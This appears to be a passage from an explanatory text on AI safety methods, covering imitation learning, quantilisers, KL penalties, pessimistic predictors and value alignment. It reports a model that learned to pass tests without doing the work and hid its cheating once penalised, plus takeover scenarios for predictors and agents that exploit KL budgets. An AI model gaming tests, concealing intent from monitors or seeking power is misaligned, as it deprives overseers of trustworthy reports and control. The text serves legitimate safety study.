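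Taylor and Christiano also disagreed about how to handle people changing their minds. A machine that learns that someone wants a particular job might keep pursuing it after the person loses interest, or even prevent them from changing their mind. Taylor wanted an explicit model of people's wish to stay free to revise their goals. Christiano replied that people don't lock in their own passing goals, so any inferred preferences that explain their behaviour well should already include that wish. His reply assumes that the learned model carries over to the machine's much wider range of options, and Taylor worried that the wish might not even be among the model's hypotheses.

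### When imitation is not safe

People do not act safely in every situation, and an AI system that imitates them copies their faults. A contributor to the online discussion *Just Imitate Humans?* raises this concern about extreme or unusual circumstances. The system could easily meet such circumstances more often than its demonstrators did, for instance because it runs as thousands of copies or holds more power than any of them.

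*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) describes a less obvious danger. Human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model that learns to predict them well has probably learned something like a planning process, but it won't have learned exactly the right one. In Krueger's example, a human plans only a limited time ahead, and the system imitating them learns to plan but doesn't learn the limit. A human courier wants to finish today's round, but an imitator that plans without a time limit might start removing hedges to shorten its walks next year.

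Krueger is unsure how much this matters. He notes that small imitation errors may be harmless, and that designers could choose models that cannot plan.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply to Krueger and to five similar arguments. They note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity. A system that did so and then let humanity die out would be an extremely poor imitation of a human, and training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from one. They therefore expect anyone who predicts disaster to justify every step leading to it.

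Cohen and Hutter attribute one of these stories to Yudkowsky. In it, the part of a predictor that decides what to compute next has the goal of accurate prediction, and might conclude that it could predict better if it controlled the world's resources. They answer with Occam's razor. Until now, that part's choices have affected only the predictor's own calculation. A model in which those choices affect nothing else explains all its experience and is simpler than one that also covers their effects on the outside world through the computer's hardware. It therefore has no reason to believe that it can influence the world. Cohen and Hutter add that predicting the next action is a very short-term goal, which gives little reason to gather power.

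In another story, from Christiano, a predictor gives substantial weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are producing its data. Those beings could then insert a harmful "prediction" at a critical moment. Cohen and Hutter point out that the beings would first have to pick out our world from all the worlds they might imitate, along with the exact place in it that the data come from. A hypothesis that picks out the same data without the beings is simpler, so a good predictor should prefer it.

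These replies are plausible for a system trained only to predict people. But they are about ideal predictors, and no experiment has tested them on a system capable of a takeover. They also have little bearing on most current language models, because developers train those further by reinforcement learning.

### What reinforcement learning adds and costs

Developers go beyond pure imitation because it limits performance. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a language model that practised on problems with checkable answers, without first seeing demonstrations of how to reason about them. Its score on a US mathematics competition for school students rose from about 16% to over 70%, but its reasoning became hard to read and mixed several languages. For the next version, DeepSeek brought back some imitation by first training the model on a small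 set of readable examples.

Much of this gain may come from making rare good answers common. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when both had many attempts. Even a model that solves a problem on only 2% of attempts has a 98% chance of solving it at least once in 200. In those tests, the original model could already produce most of the successful answers, and training made it produce them more reliably.

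Reinforcement learning makes successful tricks more common in the same way. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), a model being trained on programming tasks learned to make the tests pass without doing the work, and often wrote that it intended to do so. When the researchers penalised such statements heavily, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. In the 2026 experiments with medical rubrics and chart questions, training scores rose much faster than real quality, which is a milder form of the same problem. A model trained to imitate honest programmers would occasionally cheat too, but its training would not make cheating more frequent than it was in the data.

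If much of the benefit comes from selecting among things an imitator might do anyway, a designer can try to limit how selective the agent is.

### Quantilisers

Taylor's quantiliser does this with a single number, q. The designer chooses a base distribution γ over actions, such as how likely a human is to take each one. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random, in proportion to γ, from the top share q:

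Q(a) = γ(a)/q if a is in the top share q, and 0 otherwise

If an action straddles the cut-off, it gets the remaining probability. With q = 1, the agent imitates humans. As q approaches zero, it always takes the highest-scoring action that a human might conceivably take.

The formula never multiplies an action's probability by more than 1/q, and this limits the damage from anything the utility function leaves out. Let c(a) be the unmodelled harm done by action a, which is zero or more. Then

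E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ [γ(a)/q]·c(a) = E_γ[c]/q

According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, the expected harm with q = 0.1 is at most 10 times what it would be if the agent just imitated, and with q = 0.01 it is at most 100 times.

Suppose 90% of people on a trip take a 16-step path, 9.9% take a 12-step path, and 0.1% cut through a flower bed in 10 steps. The damage to the flowers is as bad as 200 steps, but the courier's utility function counts only steps.

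| Agent | Chance of the flower bed | Average steps | Average damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator (q = 1) | 0.1% | 15.6 | 0.2 | 15.8 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.1 | 1% | 12.0 | 2 | 14.0 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.01 | 10% | 11.8 | 20 | 31.8 |
| Maximiser | 100% | 10 | 200 | 210 |

A moderate quantiliser beats the imitator because it gets most of the available improvement while the flower bed is still rare. But the designer has to choose q without knowing the damage, and in this example q = 0.01 is already worse than imitation.

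Taylor also showed that no other rule gets more utility while keeping the same guarantee. If an agent gave any action a probability above γ(a)/q, the guarantee would fail if all the hidden harm lay in that action. The agent therefore does best by giving the top actions a probability of exactly γ(a)/q and dropping the rest. The guarantee also covers delegation. An agent that only has to reach a "good enough" score could build a maximiser to reach it, but a quantiliser is unlikely to, because people rarely build maximisers.

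The guarantee's limits come from its assumptions. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits true performance into the reward the designer wrote down and a hidden part that only the demonstrations reveal. The best strategy depends on what the hidden part can be.

- If it can be very bad but never very good, quantilising gives the best guarantee.
- If it can be very good but its harm has a known limit, either pure imitation or pure optimisation gives a better one.
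- If it has no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

The last case arises when ordinary human actions have large hidden effects that cancel out. If half of people's actions do great good and the other half do equally great harm, a quantiliser may happen to select mostly from the harmful half.

Carey tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading rewards. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for how far it leaned forward, and an agent trained to maximise this reward leaned over and fell. In another, a car was rewarded for staying far to the right, so the maximiser parked on the right-hand hill and never reached the finish. The third was a pinball game in which an agent could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, although the designer wanted normal play.

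The quantilisers did better than the maximisers in all three tasks, but somewhat worse than plain imitation in two of them. In the third, hopping, the quantiliser with q = 0.01 substantially outperformed the imitator, though larger values of q helped little. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball, one of the two tasks where imitation did better, so the guarantee was a poor guide to where quantilising would improve on imitation. The theory also doesn't account for the quantilisers having to learn from a limited number of recordings.

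The guarantee also weakens when decisions are repeated. Suppose a lawn can withstand occasional crossings but not ten in a row, and people cross it on one trip in ten. The probability of ten crossings in a row is then one in ten billion. A courier that applies q = 0.1 to each delivery separately crosses every time, because crossing is the top tenth of what people do. Each crossing is ten times as likely as it is among people, which is within the limit, but ten in a row are ten billion times as likely. To keep the guarantee, the courier has to quantilise over whole plans of ten deliveries, which is much harder to compute.

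The simplest way to approximate a quantiliser is to draw N actions from an imitator and take the one with the highest score. No action becomes more than N times as likely as it was under the imitator, so the expected harm is at most N times the imitator's. This works for N = 100, but selecting the best of a million actions takes a million samples. Contributors to a discussion published by Forethought say that training a quantiliser directly is still an open problem.

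### Penalties for departing from human behaviour

Developers of language models use a softer limit, which is easier to train with. It measures how far the agent's policy π has moved from a base policy β by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a)·log[π(a)/β(a)]

*Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) notes that a designer can either keep the KL divergence below some bound ε or subtract λ·KL from the reward. RLHF's penalty takes the second form. A q-quantiliser has a KL divergence of at most log(1/q) nats (using natural logarithms), or about 2.3 nats for q = 0.1.

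KL divergence heavily penalizes actions the base policy almost never takes, and the penalty is infinite for actions it never takes. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that total variation distance, another common measure, is worse. Under that measure, a limit of 10% lets an agent move a tenth of its probability to the highest-scoring action, however unlike the base policy's behaviour it is.

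Still, KL limits only the average departure from the base policy, while a quantiliser limits how much more likely any action can become. Under a KL limit of 10 nats on one decision, an agent can always take an action that has a one in 22,000 chance under the base policy, or take one with a one in 485 million chance about half the time. A quantiliser with q set to allow the same 10 nats would take the second action only once in 22,000 decisions.

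Cohen and colleagues identify a deeper problem. Nobody has a perfect copy of a trusted human, so β is a learned predictor. Training makes the predictor give reasonable probability to whatever the human does, and the penalty keeps the agent near the predictor, but together these don't keep the agent near the human. Suppose a human never enters the flower bed, but the predictor hasn't seen enough walks to be sure and gives entering it a probability of 0.1%. An agent that matches the predictor, entering 0.1% of the time, has a KL of zero from the predictor but an infinite KL from the human.

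The harm is rare in this example, but the paper's main theorem shows that it can become the usual outcome. The theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor that assigns weight to every computable explanation of the human's behaviour, halving the weight for each extra bit of program length. The argument has four steps.

1. Take any program that has predicted the human well so far.
2. Write a variant that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then switches to pursuing the agent's reward as well as possible.
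3. The two programs agree about all the data, so no amount of past data favours either. If the variant is Δ bits longer, it keeps at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight.
4. When the event happens, an agent that behaves like the variant therefore pays at most about Δ bits of KL in total, however long it goes on.

The extra length Δ covers a description of the reward, a description of the event, a number that sets the target score, and a small constant. Δ doesn't depend on how safe the human was. For the courier, the event could be the first snowfall. "Walk as people do" and "walk as people do until it snows, then take the shortest way through anything" fit ten thousand walks without snow equally well.

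More training data helps very little. As data accumulates, the new events still to come need longer descriptions, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest one grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem also explains how a predictor can be safe to sample from but unsafe to optimise against. An imitator that acts on its predictions would have a tiny probability of starting the snow plan. A reward maximiser searches for such possibilities and incurs a one-off penalty for adopting them.

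To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues used the language model Mixtral as the base policy. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, Mixtral wrote the student's, and a second model rewarded the agent for how positive the student sounded. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

The agents learned to say nothing; when the teacher was silent, the student tended to be silent too, and the reward model scored the student's silence as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. The agents used most of their KL budget early on to establish the silence, and maintaining it then used almost none. In longer conversations with the same total budget, agents with 10 nats were silent about as often as in shorter ones, and agents with 20 nats were silent more often. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total KL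 rather than the average per token. GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained base model's conversations to those of the 10-nat agents 85% of the time, and to those of the 20-nat agents 89% of the time.

If an agent shows a behaviour in every conversation, a budget of 10 nats should allow it only if the base policy shows it in at least about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly give a student empty replies, so the agent had probably moved further from real people than from the base policy that models them. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can push a predictor into simple, unhuman behaviour within a small budget. It doesn't test whether the behaviour is simple *because* it maximises reward, and the ideal predictor in the theorem is impossible to build. Cohen and colleagues call the result bad but not catastrophic.

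### Asking when the imitators disagree

Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing the ordinary predictor with a pessimistic one. It keeps a set M_α of the most probable models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it:

ν_α(a) = min over ν in M_α of ν(a)

A smaller α keeps more models in the set. If one model assigns a 70% probability to the human going left and 30% to the human going right, and another assigns 40% and 60%, the minimum is 40% for left and 30% for right. The remaining 30% is the probability that the agent asks the human for help.

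If the true human is among the models in the set, ν_α never gives an action more probability than the human does, so a KL limit relative to ν_α is at least as strict as one relative to the human. ν_α gives zero probability to any action the human would never take, so no finite KL limit permits that action. Cohen and colleagues describe this as a change from avoiding what the agent knows the human would never do to avoiding anything the human *might* never do.

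The drawback is that the agent sometimes stops and asks, although in theory it does so less and less over time. Unlike the confidence tests used in some behavioural clones, this rule comes with a proof that covers unfamiliar situations, but nobody yet knows how to compute the rule for a real system. An obvious approximation is to train several models and compare them, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on that where a catastrophe is possible. They also accept that staying near human behaviour limits how far a system can surpass people.

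### Values without a utility function

All these designs treat a utility function as useful but risky to optimise. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions whether such a function is the right description of human values. The paper argues that preferences leave out the meaning of the values behind them. Two people may both prefer that the courier stay off the lawn, one because grass is expensive and the other because the lawn is a memorial. A penalty of 10 could describe both preferences, but only the first person would accept a payment for the damage.

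The paper also denies that all values are comparable on one scale and that a rational agent has to maximise expected utility. It proposes instead aligning an AI system with standards that suit its social role, such as that of a general assistant, and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed. A courier would then follow the rules that residents, gardeners and recipients had settled on for couriers, and nobody would need to work out how many extra steps are worth taking to spare a lawn.

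Defenders of utility functions have a fairly strong technical reply, which is that a utility function can score whole histories, including whether someone broke a promise or walked on a memorial, so it can represent much more than prices. But this flexibility makes the function harder to learn, because the agent can no longer assume that a step on one lawn is like a step on another. Incomplete preferences remain harder for a utility function to accommodate.

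Agreed standards still have to be interpreted. Under the rule "Stay off the lawn except in an emergency", the courier would have to decide whether an urgent parcel of medicine counts by inferring what the people who wrote the rule meant. The proposal to use agreed standards changes what the agent should learn without making the learning much easier, so it gives only partial support to keeping agents at a lower level. Its practical advantage is that people can read, debate and change a written standard, which they can't easily do with the weights inside a reward model.
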